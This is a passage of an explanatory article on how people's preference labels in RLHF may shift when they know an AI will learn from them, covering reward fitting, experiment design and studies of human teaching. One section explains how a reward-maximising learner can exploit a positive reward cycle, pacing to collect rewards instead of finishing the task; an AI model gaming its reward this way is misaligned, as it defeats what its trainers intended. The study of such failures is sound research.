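# How being asked to teach an AI changes the preference labels people give

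## What a preference label is and what training assumes about it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems produce. Each judgement is recorded as a preference label, which says which of two outputs or behaviours a person judged better. The person who judges is the labeler, and the system trained on the labels is the learner. Researchers first used the method in its modern form on simulated robots and video games. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, where it helped turn a language model, which by itself only continues a text, into an assistant that answers questions.

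Training treats a label as a report of how good the outputs are. But labelers often know, or can guess, that an AI system will learn from their answers, so they may choose an answer for its effect on the system. Experiments are needed to determine whether people do this and how much it changes their labels.

### From a pick to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure that most later work follows. An agent, a program that acts in a game or simulation, plays for a while. Software cuts its play into segments of one to two seconds and shows a labeler two of them. The labeler picks the better one, calls a tie, or clicks "can't tell", which removes the pair from the data. A neural network then fits a reward function to all the picks so far. This function gives each step or output a number, the reward, with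 higher meaning better. Meanwhile the agent adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing what to do in each situation, to collect as much reward as it can. The new play supplies new segments, and the cycle repeats.

Training uses a reward function because people are too slow to judge the millions of steps on which an agent may need feedback. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the fitted function supplied it for the rest. The function therefore applies whatever the labelers put into their choices to many situations that no labeler saw.

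For language models, the outputs are written answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so it yields many labels. The reward function is a language model altered to take a prompt and an answer and return a single number. Reinforcement learning then trains the original model to produce answers with high numbers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

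RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it beside training on worked examples and training on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert also notes that developers often replace human labels with labels from other AI systems, and that the mix behind the latest models is unknown. Some newer methods adjust the policy directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward function, but Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that these methods make the same assumptions about where preferences come from.

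### The logistic formula

A preference label records which option a person picked, while a reward function assigns numbers, so training needs an assumption about how the two are related. The formula that relates them is called the preference model. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain the usual assumption that the labeler has a true reward function, which nobody else can observe, and that the labels are generated from it according to the preference model. Training then works backwards from the labels to estimate that function.

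The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If output A has reward r_A and output B has reward r_B, the probability that a labeler picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

When the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. As A pulls ahead the probability climbs towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely the stronger one is to win. Only the gap counts. Adding 100 to every reward leaves each probability where it was, so the labels can fix how much better A is than B but can never fix how good A is. (For segments of behaviour there is a further choice of what r should measure, either partial return, the sum of rewards collected within the segment, or regret, how far its decisions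 fall short of the best possible ones.)

To fit the reward function, the computer starts with a trial version and uses the formula to calculate the probability of each label people gave. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of that probability, so less likely labels get larger penalties. For example, if the function scores A one unit above B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. A label for A then has a penalty of 0.31, and a label for B has a penalty of 1.31. The computer adjusts the function in small steps until the average penalty over the whole dataset is as low as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, identifies this as logistic regression on reward differences, a technique also used in medical statistics and polling.

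For a single pair with many labels the answer comes out neatly. The cost is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of labels that A received, and so the fitted difference is the logarithm of the odds:

r_A − r_B = ln(share for A / share for B).

The formula therefore uses disagreement among labelers to estimate how much better one output is than another, based on how often people pick the worse one. If everyone always picked A, the data would show that A is better but not by how much.

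### What happens when some labelers reverse their answers

Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit, and a large number of labelers compare them. If they all answer as the formula assumes, about 73% of the labels favour A. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so the fit recovers the true difference.

Now suppose a quarter of the labelers want to teach the learner something, perhaps to encourage a good habit in B, and each gives the opposite of the answer they would otherwise have given. The share for A becomes three quarters of 73% plus one quarter of 27%, or about 62%, and the fitted difference falls to 0.47. The fitting procedure is still working correctly. It picks the difference with the lowest average loss, and on these labels the loss is 0.67 for the false difference of 0.47 and 0.70 for the true difference of 1.

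If exactly half of the labelers reverse their labels, the labels split evenly and A and B are fitted as equal. If more than half reverse, the fitted order is wrong. With 60% reversing, for example, only 45% of labels favour A, so the learner is trained towards B.

One might hope that, short of one half, reversal only shrinks the scale, and that the learner ends up with the right goal in smaller units. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their fitted rewards to a constant spread anyway, so a uniform shrinkage would have cost them nothing. But the shrinkage isn't uniform, as the same invented quarter shows when the true gap grows:

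| True difference | Share for A, no one reverses | Share for A, a quarter reverse | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 99% | 75% | 1.08 |

If a quarter of the labels are reversed, the share for A cannot exceed 75%, so the fitted difference cannot exceed 1.10, however bad B is. The fitted scores for a slightly clumsy answer and a disastrous one therefore end up much closer together than they should be. This matters when a learner has to weigh a small chance of disaster against a likely small gain.

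The designers of these methods expected some wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. A random answer is right half the time, so this allowance covers the equivalent of 5% of answers being reversed. If a quarter of labelers reversed their answers, the labels would look as if half of all labelers had answered at random. Designers could raise the allowance if they knew the rate of reversal.

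Accidental errors are spread evenly across the data, but people would probably reverse their answers to teach the AI only on pairs where there is something to teach. Suppose that such pairs make up a fifth of the data and that 60% of the answers on them are reversed. Only 12% of all answers are then reversed, but the fitted order on those pairs is wrong. A single allowance for error across all pairs can't correct this.

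Reversed labels would also be hard to notice. In the invented example, two labelers picked at random agree 61% of the time if no one reverses and 53% of the time if a quarter do. An engineer who saw the lower figure might reasonably blame difficult pairs. Real agreement rates are low enough to make this mistake easy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors, who were screened and trained, agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which they call quite high for such a complex task. In a video game, the researcher can at least check the fitted rewards against the game's own score, but an essay or a piece of advice has no such score.

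### Evaluating and teaching

Someone evaluating outputs says which one is better, whereas someone teaching chooses their answer for the effect they expect it to have on the learner. A way of choosing feedback for its expected effect is called a teaching strategy.

A child who has been learning the violin for a month gets to the end of a tune she couldn't finish last week, with several wrong notes, and her teacher says "That was really good!" This is false as an evaluation, and the teacher wouldn't say it on a competition jury, but it makes sense as teaching because the child has improved and the praise will keep her practising. If the child then plays the tune twice, once cleanly with a cramped grip on the bow and once badly with the proper grip, the teacher may well say that she prefers the second, while a jury would prefer the first. The teacher's preference label is then the reverse of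 the jury's, even though she gave it carefully and honestly.

The better performance is usually also the one to encourage. But a person might encourage the weaker one because it shows, for example, improvement, effort or a good habit that hasn't yet led to better results.

The violin pupil can understand "really good" to mean "good for this week". The logistic formula used to fit a reward function can't represent that distinction, because it contains only the two rewards, r_A and r_B. It has no term for the learner's last attempt or for what the labeler hoped to bring about, so praise for improvement is recorded as a high reward for a mediocre performance. If developers pool all labels into one dataset, that praise stays in it permanently. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues used only the latest 3,000 labels, so early praise would eventually drop out.

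This doesn't make teaching harmful in every case. In the racing game Enduro, the player scores by overtaking other cars, which a program that drives at random hardly ever does. Christiano and colleagues found that their labelers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and that the resulting agent beat one trained on the game's own score. The labelers may have been coaching a beginner, or they may have thought that closing a gap is better driving than falling behind, and their labels would look the same either way.

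The instructions also leave it unclear whether contractors should teach the AI or only judge the clips. Contractors for the Atari games read that they would be "trying to teach an AI to play Atari games", and a few lines later that they should select the clip "in which better things happen" and judge only what they saw in it. Contractors for the simulated robots had to make the same choice, but their instructions never mentioned teaching.

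*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises a related concern that, when groups of labelers want different things, the standard way of fitting rewards can give a labeler reason to misreport her preferences to pull the shared score toward what she wants. This is closer to tactical voting than to teaching, though here too labelers choose labels for their effect.

### What experimenters can change

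Few people in the field would defend the formula as a literal account of how people judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are judgements people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry. What counts as "better" depends partly on what labelers are asked to prioritize. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training labels, but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

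It is harder to tell whether labels also change when the standard stays the same and only the labeler's situation changes. Experimenters have varied three parts of that situation. The first is the purpose of the answers. Some people hear that an AI system will learn from what they do, while others do the same task without hearing it. The second is what people believe about the learner, particularly how capable they think it is, which Dandekar and colleagues study. The third is the elicitation question (the one the labeler answers, such as "Which path do you prefer?") and the training people receive before they start. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

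None of these changes alters the two outputs. If the share of labels for A depends only on r_A and r_B, it should stay the same.

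## Three readings of a label, and what an experiment must do to tell them apart

A change in labels for the same outputs would not by itself show that people are teaching. They may have had no settled preference and formed one from whatever the question brought to mind. Or they may have paid more attention because the task sounded important, in which case the only change the formula needs is a smaller allowance for error.

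A label can therefore be a report of quality with some random error, a lesson chosen for its effect on the learner, or an answer formed only when the question is asked. There are good arguments for each reading.

### A report with random error

On this reading, labelers can usually tell which output is better and label it accordingly. Their mistakes come from haste, inattention or hard comparisons, and don't depend on what anyone wants the learner to do. Christiano and colleagues built their method on this assumption, which is appealing because random mistakes average out. Suppose the true share of labels favoring output A is 73%. The observed share typically differs from this by about 4 percentage points with 100 independent labels, and by about 1.4 with 1,000. A reward function fitted to the labels also generalizes across similar outputs, so no single pair needs many labels.

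Labelers don't have to be experts, but they do have to apply the same standard, so researchers give them common instructions. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and the contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

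The same experiments provide the best evidence for this reading. The researchers also trained agents on labels from a program that always chose the clip with more of the task's true reward. If people report quality with some error, an agent trained on their labels should learn much the same thing as one trained on the program's labels, only more slowly. The results roughly fit that prediction. On the simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the true reward to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, they often did about as well as 40% fewer labels from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest human error, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labeling as possible causes of the gap.

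So these labelers can't have been doing something very different from reporting quality. But the results are weak evidence against teaching, since in most of these tasks the better clip is probably also the one to encourage, and each human result comes from a single training run. A simulated robot called Ant was an exception. The researchers asked people to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright", and the human labels then worked better than the program's. By their account, a few words of instruction made the labels more useful than an exact report of the task's reward.

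Many later studies can't help settle the matter because no people took part in them. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, note that researchers often use synthetic human feedback because studies with people are costly and complex. A simulated labeler that follows the logistic formula produces labels that reflect quality with random error because researchers programmed it to do so.

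### A lesson chosen for its effect

The case for reading labels as lessons is that a labeler who cares how the system behaves has a reason to choose the answer that leads to better behaviour. Often that means picking the output they think is better, but they have reason to pick the other one if doing so would improve the system's behaviour more.

Let V be how well the labeler expects the learner to behave in future. A labeler who teaches picks A when

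V(learner after a label for A) > V(learner after a label for B).

The quality of the two outputs matters here only through what the learner will do next.

Suppose a learner is practising parking. In clip A the car scrapes the kerb but ends up in the bay, and the labeler rates it 6 out of 10. In clip B the car approaches cleanly but stops a metre short, and the labeler rates it 4. The labeler expects the learner to repeat the winning clip and then improve on it. The scraping approach would never get much beyond a 6, while the clean one would reach a 9 once the car went a metre further. B is therefore the better lesson, even though A is the accurate report of which clip the labeler rates higher. Now suppose the labeler gives the clips the same ratings as before but believes the learner copies the winner exactly and never improves on it. Choosing B would then produce a 4 every time, so A would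 also be the better lesson.

So people can be teaching and still give the labels an honest judge would give. A labeler who knows that labels are treated as reports of quality in training, and who trusts the method to learn from them, will usually teach best by reporting quality honestly. Teaching and judging lead to different labels when people picture the learner as something like the violin pupil. Most people have taught a child or a dog something and very few know how reward fitting works, so they probably find it easy to picture the learner this way.

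Research on human teaching gives some support to this. The psychologist Mark Ho and colleagues treat praise and blame as messages from a teacher to a learner. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Lauren Treiman and colleagues as evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement to instil a norm in a system that will learn from them. Christiano and colleagues remark that their RLHF method could count as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a robot play a game to maximize the human's reward. A person who played this game well would choose each move partly for what the robot would learn from it.

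This reading is too flexible, because almost any label can be explained as a lesson if a researcher can decide afterwards what the labeler believed about the learner. To test it, the researcher has to say beforehand which output is the better lesson, and for what kind of learner.

### An answer built on the spot

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a review article of 1995, opens with a joke about baseball umpires that the researchers Tversky and Thaler had used before him. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them and another calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The first umpire is the labeler who reports quality with some error. The third stands for the view that people often have no preference until someone asks for one, and that they then construct it from the question and the situation. (No umpire in the joke makes a call in order to improve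 the batter's swing, so teaching is missing from it.)

The classic evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's (1971) *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If people have a single ranking of the bets, both questions should reveal it.

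The students chose the safer bet 51% of the time but put the higher price on it only 12% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 later priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

The students' ratings of how strongly they preferred each bet they chose rule out random error in their choices as the explanation. Sixty-five percent of the students never used the lowest rating, "slight", and the ratings were as high for choices that they later contradicted as for the rest. The totals alone don't rule it out. If the prices showed what the students really wanted and their choices were coin tosses, about 45% of answers would combine a choice of the safer bet with a higher price for the long shot, and about 6% would show the opposite reversal. The actual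 figures were 42.5% and 3.1%.

In a second experiment, with 49 pairs and buying prices instead of selling prices, the choices depended on how much each bet could lose. When the long shot carried the bigger loss, people chose the safer bet 73% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. Random choices wouldn't vary with the possible losses like this. The prices depended on how much each bet could win, which had no measurable effect on the choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, whereas someone choosing has no such starting point.

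Economists disliked this result because their theories assume what Slovic calls procedure invariance, the principle that the way people are asked should not change the order of their preferences. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the original experiments, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. They paid for careful answers, let people say they were indifferent, tested whether people were bargaining and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Labelers get plenty of repetition, but usually nobody can show them that they contradicted themselves or penalize them for it.

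Bets are very different from essays and driving clips, but an essay has more features to weigh than a bet does, so the question asked should have more influence on which features count. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with Lambert's textbook, similarly warns that preferences drift during labeling and depend on context and framing, just before it introduces the Bradley–Terry formula. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies the idea of constructed preferences to labels for language models.

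If labels depend on how people are asked for them, collecting them is a kind of survey research, a field that has long had standards for writing questions. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) judge current practice by those standards and find that it falls short, above all on construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. They point out that companies tell raters in advance what good behaviour means and then filter out or collapse disagreement. On the error reading, common instructions are good because they hold everyone to one standard. D'Alonzo and colleagues object that the instructions determine much of the answer. Their evidence is a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, so it covers what the company discloses about its raters and instructions but can't show how the same raters would have answered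 under other instructions.

On a milder version of this reading, people do have stable values, and the question only determines which of them the answer expresses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take this view, assuming that a labeler's reward function stays fixed while the wording changes how the labeler uses it. The difference matters in practice because a better question gets closer to people's values if those values are stable, but no question is the right one if the values don't exist until someone asks.

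### What each reading predicts

In the table below the outputs never change. Each row gives one thing that an experimenter could vary instead.

| What changes | Report with random error | Lesson for the learner | Answer built on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose: rating or teaching | Same order. The share for the better output may rise if people take more care. | The order can reverse on pairs where the worse output is the better lesson. | Labels can shift towards whatever the stated purpose brings to mind. |
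| The learner's past performance | No change | The same output earns more favour after poor attempts than after good ones, provided the learner will receive the feedback. | Labels can shift because an output looks better after bad ones, whether or not anything will learn. |
| Belief about the learner's ability | No change if people judge only what they see | People favour outputs that a learner of that ability can build on. | Labels can shift if the belief draws attention to risk or difficulty. |
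| Wording of the question | No change if both wordings ask for the same standard | No change if the purpose and the lesson stay the same | Labels shift towards the features that the wording mentions. |

If an experiment varies the driver's ability and the labels change, that doesn't by itself show that people teach. A clip of one or two seconds often ends before the consequences of the driving appear, so a labeler who expects a weak driver to crash a moment later may honestly rate the clip lower than if an expert were driving. That labeler would be reporting what is likely to follow, without trying to teach the driver anything.

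The stated purpose is ambiguous too. Telling people that "an AI will learn from your answers" gives them a reason to teach, but it also makes them think about learning, which may make them notice effort and progress more. They could then construct a preference for the improving output without intending to improve the learner. The effect of past performance better distinguishes teaching from a constructed preference, because a teacher has a reason to respond to past performance only when the feedback will reach the learner.

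### An experiment that isolates teaching

In the basic design, a computer randomly assigns people to at least two groups, because people who volunteer to train an AI may differ from people who volunteer to rate videos. One group reads "rate these clips" and the other reads "teach an AI with these clips". Everyone then sees the same pairs and answers the same question, such as "Which clip is better?" If the question changed along with the purpose, either change could explain a difference in the labels.

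An experiment can tell people to teach the AI, which tests whether they can do so through preference labels, or tell them only that an AI will learn from their answers, which tests whether they teach without being asked. The second version is closer to the position of most paid labelers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide a good model for much of this, although they varied the question rather than the purpose. They assigned people at random, gave each group the same 500 pairs of clips and changed only the sentence above the clips. When they had to remove someone, the replacement labeled the same pairs. They also taught everyone the task's scoring rules beforehand, so they knew which clip was better by those rules. Dandekar and colleagues varied what people believed about the learner, but even their control group read that the answers would help improve a self-driving car. Because no group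 only rated, their comparison can bear on beliefs about the learner's ability but not on whether teaching itself changes labels.

Some of the pairs should also set the better output against the better lesson, as the parking clips do, because otherwise teaching and reporting produce the same labels and the experiment will find nothing. Separate people should sort the pairs in advance, some saying which clip is better and others which one they would encourage. Suppose 60% of the rating group pick the better clip on the conflicting pairs. If the teaching group is only taking more care, its share should be higher, perhaps 70%, but if it is teaching, its share should be lower, perhaps 40%. On pairs without a conflict, teaching should make little difference.

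A third group would help to separate teaching from construction. People in it would read that the clips show an AI in training and that its engineers will look at their answers, but that the AI will not learn from those answers. They would think about learning as much as the teaching group does, and they would also know that someone would read their answers. The only difference would be that their answers would not affect the AI. If their labels matched the teaching group's, the talk of learning would be enough to explain the shift.

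Finally, the experimenter can vary what people see first. Half of each group watches the learner fail several times before the comparisons begin, and the other half watches it do well. People who are teaching should respond to this history more when their feedback will reach the learner. If the history changes the labels by the same amount in every group, contrast with the earlier clips is a better explanation than teaching.

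### Other reasons the labels might move

People in experiments tend to do what they think the experimenter wants. A participant who reads about teaching an AI may guess that the study is about teaching and try to teach. It helps to keep each group unaware of the others and to ask participants at the end what they thought the study was for. A researcher can also change who runs the study, as Grether and Plott did. The same effect can occur outside the laboratory. A company that tells contractors they are training an AI also creates an expectation, and labels given to meet it go into the training data like any others.

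Being watched could have a similar effect. People who think engineers will study their answers may choose what looks responsible, such as the cautious driver over the fast one. The third group controls for this as long as everyone reads the same wording about who will see the answers.

Fatigue is easy to overlook, and it may differ between groups if they do unequal work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people took about half as long when they didn't have to learn a particular way of comparing clips. When people learned a method in one game and then labeled clips from another, the harder method had no significant effect on their labels. The researchers suspect that it had worn people out, and those people did report more trouble concentrating. Giving every group instructions of equal length would prevent most of this, and analyzing each person's first ten labels would give some idea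 of whether fatigue matters.

Exclusions are the most serious of these problems, partly because experimenters have to check that people understood the task, and dropping those who didn't looks like good practice. But random assignment makes groups comparable only before anyone is dropped. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to use different methods, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from one trained group and 1 of 11 from the other. The remaining groups may therefore not be comparable, even though everyone in them passed the same test. In the experiment that changed only the question, they removed 33 of 60 people. Exclusion rates were similar across groups, at 50% to 59%, but the results describe only the minority who passed.

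One of their exclusion rules would be especially harmful in a study of teaching. They dropped anyone who ever preferred a clip that ended in the worst possible outcome, hitting a sheep, to one that did not. This was a sensible attention test for their purposes, but a teacher might well choose the clip with better driving and an unlucky end, so the rule would remove the people the experiment is meant to identify.

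It is safer to test whether people understand the task before assigning them to groups, and to use questions about the rules instead of their labels. After reading their instructions, people should also answer a short question, such as "What will happen to your answers?" The main analysis should include those who get it wrong, and a second analysis should leave them out. If an effect appears only in the second analysis, there is good reason to doubt it.

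### How many labelers it takes

Suppose 60% of the rating group choose a certain kind of output and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 70% in the teaching group. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that if the rise is real the experiment has an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% significance level. If every label were independent, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353 labels.

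The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much individual answers vary. Because the difference is squared, small effects take many labels to detect. A rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 labels per group.

One person's labels resemble each other. Someone who likes fast driving will like it in pair after pair, so their fiftieth label adds less information than the first label from someone new. To account for this, statisticians multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × correlation, where m is the number of labels per person and the correlation is between labels from the same person. With 50 labels per person and a correlation of only 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Each group then needs about 2,080 labels from 42 people, rather than 353 labels from eight.

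The number of people needed per group depends much more on the correlation than on how long each person works:

| Within-person correlation | 10 labels each | 50 labels each | 150 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 68 | 42 | 38 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 77 | 73 |

At a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of labels per person couldn't bring the figure below 36 people.

In the experiment that changed only the question, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had nine people per group, with 50 labels each. They had planned for ten, but in one group they couldn't find a tenth person who passed the test before the pool of participants might have changed. If the correlation between labels from the same person was 0.1, each group's 450 labels carried about as much information as 76 independent ones, enough to detect a rise from 60% to about 80% but not a much smaller one. They chose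 500 pairs based on how much data it took to show an effect in an earlier experiment, where labelers could see the relevant quantities on the screen. A change of wording is a much weaker intervention and probably needs more people. Their statistical test also compares the groups label by label, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is if one person's labels are correlated. Dandekar and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging each participant's answers and treating each person as one observation.

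Having both groups label the same pairs lowers these numbers. Some pairs are easier than others, so if the groups label different pairs, part of the difference between them comes from which pairs each group happened to get. With the same pairs, the experimenter can compare the groups one pair at a time. Suppose the 60% is an average over two kinds of pairs, with shares of 40% and 80%, and that teaching adds 10 points to each. Labels vary less around each pair's own share than around the overall average, so the requirement falls from 353 independent labels to about 290, or from 42 people to 35 if the correlation among one person's labels stays at 0.1. Using the same pairs can't remove that correlation, so it is no substitute for recruiting more people.

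Testing whether the learner's history matters more to teachers than to raters requires an even larger experiment. The experiment compares two differences, each with its own error, so detecting a gap of 10 points takes roughly twice as many people in each of four groups, or about 340 in all without the reduction from pairing. At the $3.75 per person that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid in their question experiment, this would cost about $1,300, and rather more if over half of those recruited fail the test.

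## Does feedback follow the learner's progress? Experiments with rewards, punishments and demonstrations

In the first experiments on how people teach machines, people scored single actions or demonstrated a task, rather than choosing the better of two outputs. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about preference labels. One advantage of scores is that an experimenter can show people the same action after different histories and see whether the score changes.

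### Rewards for what the robot should do next

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people trained a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Trainers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. Sophie's program used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward will eventually follow each action in each situation. It treated every reward as a response to what Sophie had just done and did not use the object the trainer had clicked.

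Trainers were told that these messages were feedback, but many used them to tell Sophie what to do next. In the clearest cases, they rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, which makes sense as a hint to pick it up but not as a comment on past work. Fifteen of the 18 trainers gave such rewards. If Sophie had just put down the eggs, the program would have counted the hint as praise for doing that.

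Trainers also changed their feedback as they learned how Sophie worked. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall as people got used to the task. In interviews, people said they gave more rewards once they realized that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie didn't react to it straight away. Many tried clicking on objects at first and gave up when it seemed to make no difference. About 70% of rewards were positive, and most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was getting much right. They may have wanted to encourage the robot, or they may have stopped punishing it because punishment seemed to have no effect.

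All the trainers knew they were teaching, and their pay depended partly on how well Sophie baked afterwards. The study had no comparison group that only rated Sophie's actions, so it can't show that teaching changed anyone's scores. It does show that trainers used rewards to give hints the program couldn't interpret. Such hints aren't false reports, and a learner can use them if it is designed to. In another paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to use guidance, and in a second user study it learned significantly better on several measures.

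### Showing a task and doing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, did compare people who were teaching with people who weren't, but they studied demonstrations instead of scores. They recruited 60 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to move around a grid with three possible goals. Everyone knew which goal held the reward. People in the "do" group earned a bonus for reaching it. People in the "show" group earned a bonus based on how well a partner did on the task after seeing their moves. The partner didn't know which goal held the reward.

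Suppose the goal is in the upper right. A person can reach it equally quickly by going up and then right, or right and then up. But someone heading for the lower right would also start by going right, so going up first is stronger evidence that the goal is the upper one. As an invented example, suppose people heading for the upper goal go up first 50% of the time, and people heading for the lower goal do so 10% of the time. If an observer starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely, then after seeing someone go up first, they should give the upper goal a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If the person goes right first, the probability is 36%.

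The model in *Showing versus Doing* assumes that a teacher chooses routes according to what an observer would conclude from them:

P(route | goal, when showing) ∝ P(goal | route, to an observer)^α.

The exponent α measures how hard the teacher tries to pick the most informative route. With the numbers above, a teacher goes up first 70% of the time at α = 1 and 84% of the time at α = 2. Someone who only wants to reach the goal has no reason to go up first more or less than 50% of the time.

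People behaved much as the model predicts. For two of the goals, the researchers could class one way of reaching the goal as more informative. Each goal came up three times, and the show group used the more informative way on an average of 1.82 of the three trials, compared with 1.05 in the do group. The show group also swerved more often on the way to the remaining goal, which the model had not predicted.

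In a second experiment, again with 60 people, some tile colours were safe and others took away points. The do group took efficient routes. The show group wandered across several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them, which anyone judging efficiency would see as poor performance. The researchers then gave both sets of routes to a standard program for inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that the person is simply doing the task. The program learned the values of the tiles better from the show group's routes.

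So people will do a task less efficiently in order to teach it. But these participants were told to show another person how to do the task and were paid a bonus for it. A paid labeler who reads in passing that an AI will learn from the answers has much weaker reasons to teach.

### Praise that leads a learner in circles

People who give rewards to teach could mean them as reinforcement or as communication, a distinction made in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019). A dog owner who means a biscuit as reinforcement expects the dog to do whatever earns more biscuits, while one who means it as communication expects the dog to work out that its last step was correct.

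The difference matters when a task has several steps. Suppose a dog called Fido is two steps from the house, and his owner gives him a biscuit for each step towards it and does nothing when he steps back. Walking into the house gets Fido two biscuits and ends the lesson. If he only wants biscuits, he should stay outside and keep stepping forward and back, which gets him a biscuit every other step for as long as he likes.

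This remains true if Fido is somewhat impatient and values a biscuit one step from now at 90% of a biscuit now. Going in is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 biscuits. Pacing back and forth is worth 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ and so on, or about 5.3 biscuits. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. The owner can break it by rewarding Fido only when he reaches the house, or by punishing each backward step. In this example, each punishment would have to outweigh about 0.7 of a biscuit.

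A learner that reads biscuits as messages doesn't have this problem. It considers each behaviour the owner might want and asks how likely that owner would have been to give the feedback so far:

P(target behaviour | history) ∝ P(target behaviour) × the product of P(feedback | action, target behaviour) over all steps.

A learner that gets a biscuit for each forward step infers that the target is much more likely to be "go into the house" than "walk back and forth", so it goes in.

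Ho and colleagues tested whether people mean their rewards as incentives. If they do, they should avoid positive reward cycles, or at least correct them once a learner starts pacing. In three sets of experiments, people gave feedback on isolated actions by virtual dogs, trained a dog programmed to improve, and taught real learning algorithms, some of which maximized rewards while others treated them as messages. Across all three sets, people showed a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as messages. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), an earlier conference paper by the same group, reported the same result from two experiments, but it shares some data with the later article, so it isn't an independent confirmation. People also seem to expect others to read feedback this way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues,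 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

This result fits honest reporting just as well as it fits the idea that preference labels are lessons. A judge who marked each of Fido's steps right or wrong, without trying to teach him, would create the same cycle. In the communication model, feedback depends on the action and the behaviour the teacher wants, not on the learner's progress. The experiments do rule out the assumption that a learner can safely add up people's scores and try to maximize the total.

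### The same step from a bad dog and a good one

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether the learner's progress affects the feedback people give. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, the trainer set a slider that ran from a scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers coded the responses from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

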